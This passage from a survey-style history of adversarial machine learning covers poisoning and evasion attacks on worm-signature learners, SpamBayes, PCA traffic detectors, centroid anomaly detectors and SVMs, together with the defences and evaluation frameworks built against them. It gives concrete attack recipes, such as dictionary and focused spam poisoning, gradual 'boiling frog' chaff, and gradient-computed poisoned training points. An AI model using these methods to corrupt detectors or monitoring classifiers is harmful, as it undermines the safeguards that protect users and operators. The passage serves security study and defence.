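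Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), describe a "red herring" attack on this method. The worm's author chooses α strings that the worm does not need and includes each one in each copy with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of these strings will have turned up in every sample by chance, so they end up in the signature. Any later copy that lacks one of them gets past the filter. The expected share of copies that get through is

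F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

If a worm uses 400 unneeded strings, or red herrings, and each copy contains any given one with probability p = 0.995, about 242 of the strings are still in the signature after 100 samples, and 70% of new copies evade it. After 500 samples, about 33 strings are left, and 15% of new copies evade the signature. Polygraph eventually finds the right signature, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues considered a scenario favourable to the defender, in which Polygraph could stop a worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers. With red herrings, the worm infected 33% of them.

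More careful labelling would not prevent this attack, because all the samples are real worms with correct labels. Kearns and Li's bound does not cover it either, because in their model the genuine examples resemble the data the classifier will meet later. Here the attacker writes every worm sample and can make later copies different. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a later talk, gives lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm of this type, not only Polygraph, can find the right signature when an adversary interferes.

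Chung and Mok poisoned Autograph, a signature learner, to make it block legitimate traffic. Autograph generates its blocking rules from the traffic of computers that behave suspiciously. The attacker's computer first does something suspicious and then sends traffic that resembles normal requests, so the resulting rules block normal requests too.

### Teaching SpamBayes to block legitimate mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends spam full of words used in legitimate email, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail.

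In the study, an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, such as weekly. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the header, and the attack emails are always labelled "spam". That label is correct, so a person sorting the training mail by hand would also apply it. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who could get emails labelled as legitimate into the training data could mount more powerful attacks.

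SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / ( N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w) )

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. With 5,000 of each, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails has a score of 5/55, or about 0.09, so it counts strongly towards "legitimate". Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word brings the number of spam emails to 5,101, of which 106 contain it. The score rises to about 0.68, so the word now counts towards "spam".

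The filter then adjusts the raw score for words with little evidence:

f(w) = [ s·x + N(w)·P(w) ] / [ s + N(w) ]

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the score of a word the filter has never seen, and s determines how much weight x gets. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, the adjustment hardly changes the score of the word in the example. But the score of a word that was not in the training data rises from 0.5 to above 0.99 after the 101 attack emails, because the word has now appeared only in spam. Unusual words, such as the names of new products or business partners, are therefore the easiest to poison.

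SpamBayes scores an email using at most 150 words from the email, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the word scores into a number between 0 and 1 with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent statistical tests. By default, SpamBayes labels an email legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate email, since the user has to go looking for it.

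An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should put as many words as possible in each attack email. Adding a word raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers an email's overall score, so adding words cannot weaken the attack. The ideal attack email would contain every word the victim might receive, and a dictionary is a practical approximation.

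In a "focused" attack, the attacker knows what a particular email will say and needs to include only that email's words in the attack emails. A company could use this to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, with attack emails that list the competitor's name, products and employees.

### What 101 emails did to the filter

The researchers tested the dictionary attack on the TREC 2005 collection, which is based on mail from Enron and contains 39,399 legitimate emails and 52,790 spam emails. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added different numbers of attack emails. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of an English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. A third simulated the ideal attack by including every word.

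With 101 Usenet attack emails, about 1% of the training data, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack emails that used the dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that occur in real email. The ideal attack soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. None of the attacks had much effect on how it labelled spam.

The 101 emails were about 2% of the examples labelled spam. At that share, Kearns and Li's bound only rules out guaranteeing an error rate below about 2%, and a learner that minimises disagreements could keep its error to about 8% under their assumptions. Those assumptions are generous, since no classifier is always right about real mail. Even so, much of the 36% seems to come from the way SpamBayes learns rather than from a limit on all learners. SpamBayes scores each word separately, and its formula doesn't limit how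 many words a single email can affect.

The attack also looks smaller when measured in emails than in words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 Usenet attack emails, 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many words as all 10,000 original emails combined. An attack email was therefore about as long as 300 ordinary ones, and a filter's owner could easily notice it by its length. The researchers thought an attack with fewer words would be harder to detect, but they considered the number of messages more visible than the number of words.

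The test of the focused attack used 5,000 emails, with 20 legitimate ones picked at random as targets. The attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word in a target. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, 60% of the targets changed from "legitimate" to "unsure" or "spam". A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attack worked 32% of the time.

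Guessing a minority of the words is often enough because the scores of words in the attack emails rise a lot, while the scores of all other words fall only slightly as the total amount of spam grows. In the example above, the word's score would have fallen from 0.091 to 0.089 if the attacker had left it out.

Attackers could also use poisoning to get spam delivered. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that considers each word separately cannot distinguish them. Training the filter on the harmless message as legitimate email makes it more likely to deliver the advertisement. Nelson later tested an attack of this kind on SpamBayes, with attack emails labelled as legitimate.

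There is little evidence about how often spammers used these attacks. Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks, though the senders' intent can't be determined from the emails. None of them advertises anything, and three contain many rare words that a filter trained on these emails would probably learn to treat as signs of spam.

### Testing each email before training on it

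Nelson and colleagues proposed a form of sanitisation called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how each new email affects the filter. The owner trains one small filter on 20 existing emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares how well the two label a further 50 emails. After five repetitions with different samples, the owner discards the new email if it did too much harm on average.

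They tried this on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of the dictionary attack. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack emails and discarded no ordinary spam.

The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and the margin is narrow. A filter trained on 20 emails is so unstable that even ordinary spam could damage it considerably. The researchers had already seen the results when they noted that a cut-off would work, and they did not test an attacker who uses shorter word lists to stay below it.

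RONI failed completely against focused attacks. A focused attack email harms one message that has not arrived yet, so it may do no measurable harm to the mail the owner already has. Any test on past data has this limit, and adding more emails to the test would not remove it unless some resembled the target.

The second defence kept the poisoned data but moved the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so the spam may still score higher. The owner trains a filter on half the data and uses the other half to find thresholds that separate the two classes. With this method SpamBayes never labelled a legitimate email as spam, and labelled only a moderate number "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data, so users would still have had to sort through it.

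### Widening a traffic detector's idea of normal

In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned a detector of unusual traffic on large networks, including denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. They used data from Abilene, a network that connected 12 sites in the United States. It had 144 flows, one for each combination of origin and destination, including traffic that entered and left at the same site. Nelson, who took part in the study, also describes it in his dissertation.

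The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic rises and falls in regular patterns, so a few directions account for most of the normal variation. The detector ignores variation in these directions and raises an alarm if the remaining variation is too large.

Suppose there are two independent flows, and the detector uses PCA to find the one direction in which traffic varies most, which it treats as normal. Flow 1 typically varies by 10 units and flow 2 by 2, so the normal direction is that of flow 1, and a sudden increase of 30 units in flow 2 sets off the alarm. To prevent this, the attacker adds irregular bursts of extra traffic, called chaff, to flow 2 while the detector is collecting training data. If flow 2 now varies by 12 units, its direction becomes the normal one, and the later increase does not set off the alarm.

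The study compared attackers with different amounts of information. An uninformed attacker adds chaff without looking at existing traffic. A locally informed attacker sees some of the traffic and adds more chaff when the volume is already high, so the same amount of chaff increases the variation more. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on the whole network. In the successful attacks, poisoning made the detector miss eight to ten times as many denial-of-service attacks as before.

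A sudden burst of chaff could look abnormal, and the detector might exclude it from the training data. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker therefore starts with a little chaff and adds more every week, so that each retraining makes the detector more tolerant of the next increase. The researchers tried weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. Chaff doubles in about five weeks at 15% growth and in about 70 weeks at 1%. The two faster schedules made the detector miss considerably more attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

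The researchers' replacement, ANTIDOTE, uses PCA-Grid, which measures variation in a way that a few extreme values can hardly affect. Bursts of chaff therefore have less influence on which directions count as normal. ANTIDOTE also sets the alarm threshold differently, because the usual rule would have flagged too much normal traffic with PCA-Grid.

The same poisoning attacks succeeded about half as often against ANTIDOTE. Since poisoning had increased the original PCA detector's missed attacks eight- to tenfold, this still means four to five times as many missed attacks as with the unpoisoned PCA detector. On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed only slightly worse than the original.

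### How far an attacker can move a detector's centre

Experiments like these measure only the attacks that were tried, and a better attack might achieve more. Kloft and Laskov (2010; journal version 2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, because security depends on what could happen, not on what happens on average. They chose a detector simple enough that they could work out the best possible attack.

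A centroid detector represents each piece of network traffic as a point. It averages its training points to find their centre and flags any new point further than a radius r from that centre. The detector learns continuously, so every point it accepts becomes training data and moves the centre slightly. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful point that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state and can add new points but cannot change old ones.

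The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point on the edge of the accepted region, on the straight line from the centre to the harmful point. A point further out would set off the alarm, and a point in any other direction would move the region less towards the harmful point. Each new point shifts the region slightly, so the attacker can place the next one slightly further out.

Suppose the detector starts with n points and keeps all its data. When the first attack point arrives, there are n + 1 points in the average, so a point at distance r moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the distance moved, measured in radii, is

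D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Each attack point moves the centre less than the one before because the training set keeps growing. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance. With n = 1,000, moving it by five radii takes at least about 147,400 points. Nelson and Joseph had reached a similar conclusion in 2006 and considered it favourable to the defender.

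But a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. If it instead keeps the number of points at n by discarding an old one whenever a new one arrives, every attack point can move the centre by r/n, and

D = i/n

Moving the centre by five radii now takes only 5,000 points. This number is exact if the detector removes the equivalent of an average point each time, and holds on average if it removes a random one. Removing the oldest point each time does not make the detector any safer.

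Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector with 100 training points that removes the existing point closest to each new one. At each step, they solved an optimisation problem to find the most damaging next point, an approach that researchers later applied to many other learners. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, although this rule seems safer because an attack point would often replace an earlier one. The centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with many dimensions the rule was less secure than removing an average point.

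### Limiting the attacker's share of traffic

All these calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. In practice legitimate traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the new points, and the detector removes an average point each time. On average, each new point then moves the centre outwards by ν/n radii and back by (1 − ν)D/n radii. The pull back gets stronger as the centre moves away, and the two are equal when

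D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the centre can never move further than this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move it by only about 0.05 radii. After 500,000 steps of a simulation with that share, the centre had moved almost exactly as far as the theory predicts.

For a detector with 1,000 points, the formulas give these minimum requirements:

| Distance in radii | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, old data discarded | Share of traffic, old data discarded |
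| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 221 | 200 | 17% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 | 83% |

The last column assumes that the detector goes on accepting all legitimate traffic. Once the centre has moved, however, some legitimate points may fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points grows. Kloft and Laskov suggest that the operator monitor the false positive rate, and stop the learning and restore an earlier, safe state if it exceeds a limit α. The maximum average movement is then

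D ≤ ( ν + α(1 − ν) ) / ( (1 − ν)(1 − α) )

If an attacker controls 5% of the traffic, a limit of 0.1% false positives raises the maximum only from 0.053 to 0.054 radii, while a limit of 2.5% raises it to 0.080. The protection therefore depends on someone checking the alarms to find out which are false.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on real web traffic. They used 2,950 normal requests to a server at their research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types from Metasploit, a tool for testing network security. They represented each request as a point based on which three-byte sequences it contained. The detector trained on 250 normal requests and discarded the old point nearest to each new one that arrived.

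Some points don't correspond to any request that someone could send. The attacker solved this problem by joining pieces of normal requests in the right proportions, which made the attack requests very long. To keep the server from reacting to these pieces, the attacker could put them in a part of the request that servers are supposed to ignore.

In this test the attacker controlled all the new traffic. The detector accepted each of the 20 attacks after the attacker had replaced between 0 and 35% of the training points (at most about 88). Where the figure was 0, the detector missed the attack even without poisoning.

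The centre moved about half as fast as the formula for discarding an average point predicts, so even the hardest attack had to move it less than a fifth of a radius. At such short distances, a detector that keeps all its data is hardly safer than one that forgets, as the first row of the table shows. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps more. By the formula for limited traffic, the hardest attack would have required about 15% of all requests. One attacker would struggle to send that much to a busy web server unnoticed, but could easily do so on a server with few visitors.

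## 2006 to 2014: From separate tests to a general method of security evaluation

The early attack studies measured different things. Fogla and colleagues counted packets, Lowd and Meek counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and Nelson and colleagues reported the share of legitimate mail that a poisoned filter misclassified. Nobody could tell from these figures whether traffic detectors were easier to fool than spam filters. Each study also designed its attack for one application, so it gave little help to anyone testing a different kind of classifier. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues complain that security evaluation often had to start over for each application.

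### Rare intrusions and false alarms

Cárdenas and Baras (2006) start *Evaluation of Classifiers* with the problem that intrusions are rare compared with normal events, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. This happens even when attackers do nothing clever.

Suppose a detector examines a million events, 100 of which are intrusions. It catches all 100, but its false positive rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 normal events, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The detector's accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

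The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value:

PPV = pD / ( pD + (1 − p)F )

Here p is the share of events that are intrusions, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. For a detector that catches every intrusion, the formula gives:

| Intrusions | PPV with 1% false positives | PPV with 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 events | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 events | 1% | 9% |
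| 1 in 1,000,000 events | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Researchers usually compare detectors with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Neither rate depends on how common intrusions are, so a detector has the same ROC curve in every row of the table. Cárdenas and Baras add that people have no feeling for very small false positive rates and find it hard to judge whether 0.1% is much better than 0.5%. If one event in 10,000 is an intrusion, one alarm in 11 is real at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with one in 51 at 0.5%.

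Their alternative, the B-ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false. They draw a separate curve for each plausible value of p, since the operator rarely knows it. Other researchers had assigned a cost to each kind of error and compared expected costs, but the choice of those costs is subjective.

### An attacker who decides how often to attack

In practice p depends partly on the attacker. Cárdenas and Baras work through a case in which the attacker can change nothing else. A poor detector raises an alarm for 75% of intrusions and 50% of normal events, and an operator decides which events to investigate. If the operator ignores all alarms, the share of wrong decisions is p. If the operator investigates whenever there is an alarm, it is

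0.5(1 − p) + 0.25p = 0.5 − 0.25p

The attacker knows the operator's strategy and picks the p that causes the most errors. Against an operator who ignores alarms, the attacker attacks all the time and every decision is wrong. Against one who follows them, the attacker stops attacking, and the operator wastes time on half of all events. But the operator can also choose at random, ignoring the detector one time in five and following it otherwise. The error rate is then

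0.2p + 0.8(0.5 − 0.25p) = 0.4

whatever the attacker does. No strategy can guarantee less, because with p at 40% every strategy makes at least 40% errors. Cárdenas and Baras call an evaluation like this secure, meaning that no attacker with the assumed abilities can make the result worse than the reported figure.

In what Cárdenas and Baras call an evaluation attack, the attacker is assumed to want the opposite of whatever the defender is measuring. This assumption can imply strange behaviour, such as stopping an attack just to waste the operator's time. It can be too pessimistic, but the performance guarantee holds even if the real attacker wants something else. The alternative is to give the attacker a separate aim, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their spammer. That is more realistic, but if the analyst guesses the aim wrong, the classifier can do worse than the evaluation predicted.

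The same approach works when nobody has examples of attacks. In one of their cases, selfish devices on a wireless network shorten the random waiting times that are meant to give every device a turn. The network's rules specify the honest waiting times, but past cheating is a poor guide to future cheating because the cheater can change patterns. The analyst therefore looks for the pattern that delays detection longest and evaluates the detector against it.

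Cárdenas and Baras borrowed this approach from cryptography, where a designer states what an adversary knows and can do before claiming that a cipher is secure. They acknowledged that finding the worst attack is often computationally infeasible. Each of their secure evaluations gives a single number, and they left open how to evaluate security with performance curves.

### Finding the best attack and proving a limit

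Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, wanted proofs about the attacker's best attack. As Kloft and Laskov later described the method, the analyst first specifies how the learner works and expresses the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise. The analyst then adds the attacker's constraints, such as a maximum share of the traffic, and finds the best attack within them, by proof or by numerical optimisation. Finally, the analyst calculates a limit on what this attack can achieve or on how much effort it takes.

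For example, a spammer might be able to change ten words in an email to get it past a linear filter. The best attack changes the ten words whose weights lower the email's score the most. If the ten largest weights in the filter, ignoring signs, add up to 15, then no choice of ten words, tried or untried, can get an email through if it scores 15 or more above the threshold.

Laskov and Kloft applied the method to the centroid detector and derived limits on how far an attacker can move its centre. They assumed that the attacker knows the trained model, following Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They also considered this assumption fairly realistic for anomaly detectors, since an attacker who can listen to the same traffic can train much the same model.

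But each proof covers one kind of learner and one kind of attack, and Kloft and Laskov doubted that a theory covering every attack could be meaningful. Deriving the best attack would be much harder on a commercial spam filter with dozens of separate tests than on a centre of gravity.

### What spreading the weights gains

The filter in the ten-word example is vulnerable because of its largest weights. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) studied this weakness in spam filters. It assumed a spammer who knows the weights and can add or misspell up to a fixed number of words in each email. A linear learner gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, so the spammer would change those words. Even a spammer who can't see the weights could guess many of those words.

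Suppose two filters use the same ten spam words and block any email that scores 5 or more. The uneven filter gives two of the words a weight of 4 and the rest 0.25, while the even filter gives each word a weight of 1. A spam email with all ten words scores 10 on both. Misspelling the two heavily weighted words gets it past the uneven filter, but getting past the even filter takes six misspellings. However, the even filter is more likely to block legitimate email. A legitimate email containing five of the weaker words scores only 1.25 on the uneven filter, but it scores 5 on the even filter and is blocked.

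One of Kolcz and Teo's methods, averaging, trains many linear classifiers on the same emails, each with a different random selection of the words, and averages their weights. When a selection leaves out the strongest words, the weaker ones get larger weights. Training takes longer, but the result is still a single linear filter, so classifying an email takes no more time. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) wrote in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* that the argument that averaging evens out the weights rested on intuition and some experimental support. They noted that averaging closely resembles the random subspace method, which researchers already used to improve accuracy, so it might not reduce accuracy much on ordinary mail. They tested this method and bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the emails, and concluded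 only that the results gave some hints that such combinations could be useful.

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis had already warned against relying on single features, and modified the support vector machine to withstand the deletion of features. Spreading the same total weight over more features does not help, however, if an attacker can change every feature slightly, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The damage then depends on the total size of the weights. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* makes the more general point that the right penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of evasion attack.

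### Reactive and proactive arms races

*Multiple classifier systems under attack*, another 2010 paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, tests such systems with an evaluation method that the three were still developing. In 2014 they published a general framework for such tests, citing the arms race between attackers and designers as their motivation.

Biggio and colleagues use image spam as an example. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into pictures, which text-only filters could not analyse. Designers responded with software that extracts text from pictures and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to each picture, which defeated both. Researchers next trained classifiers on visual features that distinguish spam images from photographs and charts. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues don't claim that the classifiers caused this, since pictures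 also required more time and bandwidth from spammers than text did.

They call this a reactive arms race, because each side waits for the other's move and the filter is always open to the next trick. In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates likely attacks before deploying the classifier and fixes the weaknesses they reveal. This can't stop the race, but attackers should need more time and skill for each step. However, Biggio's co-authors and others had shown that in some abstract models, a defender who learns from each attack can compete with one who plans ahead.

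### Describing the attacker

To simulate an attack, the analyst has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through, and depends on the type of violation and on how targeted the attack is. Biggio and colleagues divide knowledge into five items and capability into four, and fill them in for three applications:

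| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint system | Intrusion detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Knowledge** | | | |
| Training data | Not needed | Only whom to impersonate | No |
| Features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning algorithm and type of classifier | Yes | No | Only that it learns from normal traffic |
| Trained parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Feedback from the classifier | Not needed | No | No |
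| **Capability** | | | |
| Data the attacker can influence | Operating data | Operating data | Training data |
| Change in the proportions of the classes | None | None | Up to half of the training data is malicious |
| Examples the attacker controls | All spam | All impostors' attempts | All injected packets |
| Features the attacker can change | Any words, up to a limit | One of the two matching scores | All byte frequencies |

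The pessimistic choice is to assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. If the test also uses the best possible attack, the result is a lower limit on the classifier's performance. Assuming that the attacker knows less gives higher performance figures, but they hold only as long as the designer can keep the remaining details secret.

These assumptions determine the attack strategy, which states how the proportions of the classes change, what share of each class the attacker alters, and how the features of those examples change. For each class, the analyst then treats the data as a mixture:

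p(x | y) = p(x | y, altered) · P(altered | y) + p(x | y, unaltered) · P(unaltered | y)

Here y is the class and x is the features. The unaltered part has the same distribution as the data the designer collected, so the stationarity assumption still holds for that part. The training data and the test data have separate mixtures because an attacker may alter one and not the other. If the attacker alters nothing, the evaluation is the same as the ordinary test.

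A short program builds the data sets from this model. For each example, it picks a class at random in the specified proportions, decides at random whether the example is altered, and draws one from the matching pool. If half the mail is spam and the spammer disguises 40% of the spam, a test set of 10,000 emails will contain about 5,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 ordinary spam emails and 2,000 disguised ones. The analyst can fill the pool of altered examples using any attack technique, including those from earlier studies. In some poisoning attacks, each new example depends on the current training set, so the program has to add the altered examples one at a time.

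The analyst then trains and tests the classifier as usual, and repeats the procedure with larger attack budgets or different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The resulting security evaluation curve starts at the ordinary test result, and the more slowly it falls, the more robust the classifier is to that attack. This partly supplies the performance curves that Cárdenas and Baras had found missing.

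### Three applications

The spam test compared eight linear filters that did about equally well on ordinary mail, using emails from the TREC 2007 collection. The attacker, the budget and the performance measure resembled Kolcz and Teo's. The measure is the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, so it ranges from zero to 0.1 for a filter that catches all spam. The simulated spammer always makes the change that lowers the email's spam score most, until the budget runs out. For a linear filter, no other choice of words can lower the score further, so the curves show the worst case for each budget. Logistic regression with 20,000 words had the highest curve, and choosing it sacrifices no accuracy on ordinary mail.

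Biggio and colleagues tested the face and fingerprint system with matching scores from 517 people. For each trait, every person had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores. The system accepts someone if the two scores together are sufficiently more likely to come from a genuine user than from an impostor. A perfect copy of the fingerprint alone got about 70% of impostors accepted, although many people had expected that an attacker would have to forge both traits.

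This can happen because the system treats the traits as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios. Suppose it requires a combined ratio of 100. If the copied fingerprint is 10,000 times as likely to come from the genuine user, and the impostor's own face is 20 times as likely to come from an impostor, the combined ratio is 500 and the system accepts the impostor. A strong enough match on one trait outweighs a mismatch on the other, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the formula.

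In the intrusion detection test, the classifier that performed best without an attack did not perform best under attack. Like PAYL, the detector used byte frequencies, but it learned what is normal with a one-class support vector machine. A setting called γ controls how closely the model follows individual training packets, from a smoother region at low γ to a narrow peak around each packet at high γ. The detector trained on 20,000 normal packets from one day, and the test used 20,000 normal packets from the next day plus 205 malicious packets from known intrusions.

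The attacker injects packets with exactly the byte frequencies of the later intrusions. Shuffling an intrusion's bytes preserves these frequencies but makes the packet harmless, so it causes no incident that would lead the operator to discard the day's data. Without poisoning, a γ of 0.5 did slightly better than 0.01. Once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, the model with a γ of 0.5 did worse, and its performance fell steeply. With a γ of 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30% of the data, and then declined only slightly. The higher γ was more vulnerable because the model formed narrow peaks around the attack packets too, and the later intrusions fell inside them.

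Biggio and colleagues recommend the lower γ unless the designer can rule out an attacker who supplies more than 1% of the training data. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the injected packets matched the test intrusions exactly, which is the worst case for a detector with narrow peaks. An attacker who later had to modify the intrusion might gain less from the injected packets.

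The framework lets analysts compare classifiers within one application, as in these tests, but it provides no common unit for measuring attacks that use words, forged fingerprints or packets. Analysts working on other applications can reuse its description of the attacker and its procedure. Whether spam filters are easier to fool than traffic detectors is still unknown, and may not be a very useful question.

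### Attacks that the analyst does not try

The method tests only attacks that the analyst thinks of. The spam curves cover adding and misspelling words, but a spammer who puts the text into a picture would get past all eight filters without doing either. Biggio and colleagues offer only general guidelines for simulating attacks, because the details depend on the application. They also concede that their results depend on the data used, unlike those of a mathematical analysis. However, they argue that such an analysis needs a full model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very hard to develop for a real system.

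A test can also mislead when the analyst has the right kind of attack in mind but carries it out badly. In the spam test, ranking the words by weight gives the exact best attack. In the intrusion test, however, the packets were chosen on the intuition that matching the later intrusions would do the most harm. Other packets might do far more damage to the smooth detector, so its nearly flat curve is evidence only about the attack that was tested. The same problem affected many claims about the robustness of deep networks, which researchers later refuted by attacking the defences again with better optimisation.

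## 2012 to 2023: Training points computed to raise a model's overall error

An attacker who knows how the learner works and has similar data can calculate which poisoned examples would do the most damage. Kloft and Laskov did this for a detector that consists of little more than a centre and a radius. From 2012, researchers extended the calculation to ordinary classifiers, mostly for indiscriminate attacks on availability, in which the attacker wants as many errors as possible, no matter which inputs are misclassified.

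### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The learner retrains on whatever the attacker adds, so the attacker's problem has two levels:

maximise L(D_val, ŵ) over D_p, where ŵ is the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the set of poisoned examples, and w is the model's weights. D_val is a separate validation set that stands in for the data the model will later classify. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker uses the loss because it changes gradually with the weights, while the number of errors changes in jumps.

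Suppose a spam filter uses a single feature and puts its threshold halfway between the average legitimate email and the average spam email. Nine legitimate training emails average 0 and the spam averages 10, so the threshold is 5. The attacker adds one email with the value x, labelled legitimate. The legitimate average becomes x/10 and the threshold becomes 5 + x/20, so each unit of x moves the threshold by 0.05. The attacker multiplies 0.05 by the rate at which the validation loss rises with the threshold to get the gradient, then moves x in the direction that increases the loss. An email at x = 20 raises the threshold to 6, and the filter then delivers a spam email with a value of 5.5.

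A short formula gives the threshold here, but most learners find their weights through a long optimisation, which makes it much harder to calculate how the weights would change if one training example moved. The attacks below differ mainly in how they calculate this change or avoid the calculation.

### One mislabelled digit

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated it for the support vector machine (SVM). This learner looks for a boundary with a margin on either side that is as free of training examples as possible. Its hinge loss for one example is

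max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

where g(x) is the classifier's score and y is the correct class, written as +1 or −1. A positive example that scores 1 or more costs nothing, one that scores 0.4 costs 0.6, and one that scores −2, on the wrong side of the boundary, costs 3.

Training examples well outside the margin have no influence on the boundary's position. Those exactly on the margin's edge have some influence, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum influence that a setting called C allows.

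The attacker in this study knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and can draw a validation set from the same source. The attacker first copies a training example from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. After retraining the SVM with this example included, the attacker calculates how the boundary would change if the example moved slightly. This is possible because a trained SVM satisfies known optimality conditions, and one of them requires every example on the edge of the margin to stay exactly on the edge. When the poisoned example moves slightly, the influence of the edge examples must change just enough to keep them there, and a set of linear equations gives the change.

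The attacker then moves the example a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and repeats this until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no example changes group, for instance by leaving the edge of the margin. The starting point also matters, because if the poisoned example drifts into the group without influence, moving it no longer changes the boundary and the search stops.

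For a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the poisoned example moves further away, just as the filter in the example above would have reached a threshold of 9 with an email at x = 80. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited how far the example could move. Their method also works on SVMs with curved boundaries, and it produces an input that the attacker can submit. Some earlier attacks on such models produced only a point in the learner's internal representation.

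They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, using linear SVMs trained to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack visibly altered the poisoned images. For example, it straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled "1", making it look more like a 1.

The training set contained only 100 images, so the single poisoned image was about 1% of the data. With 784 pixels per image, the SVM also had far more weights than examples, so one image could move the boundary a lot. Biggio and colleagues call these runs "exemplary". In other runs, averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned images but varied a great deal between sets.

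They acknowledged that the method assumes control over labels, which a real attacker may not have. A spammer, for example, cannot make users label a message as legitimate. But some services give outsiders this control, such as PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDFs that lets users confirm or correct its verdicts. For emails or programs, the attacker must also find a real file whose features match the calculated ones, which is much harder than drawing a digit.

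### Flipped labels and selected features

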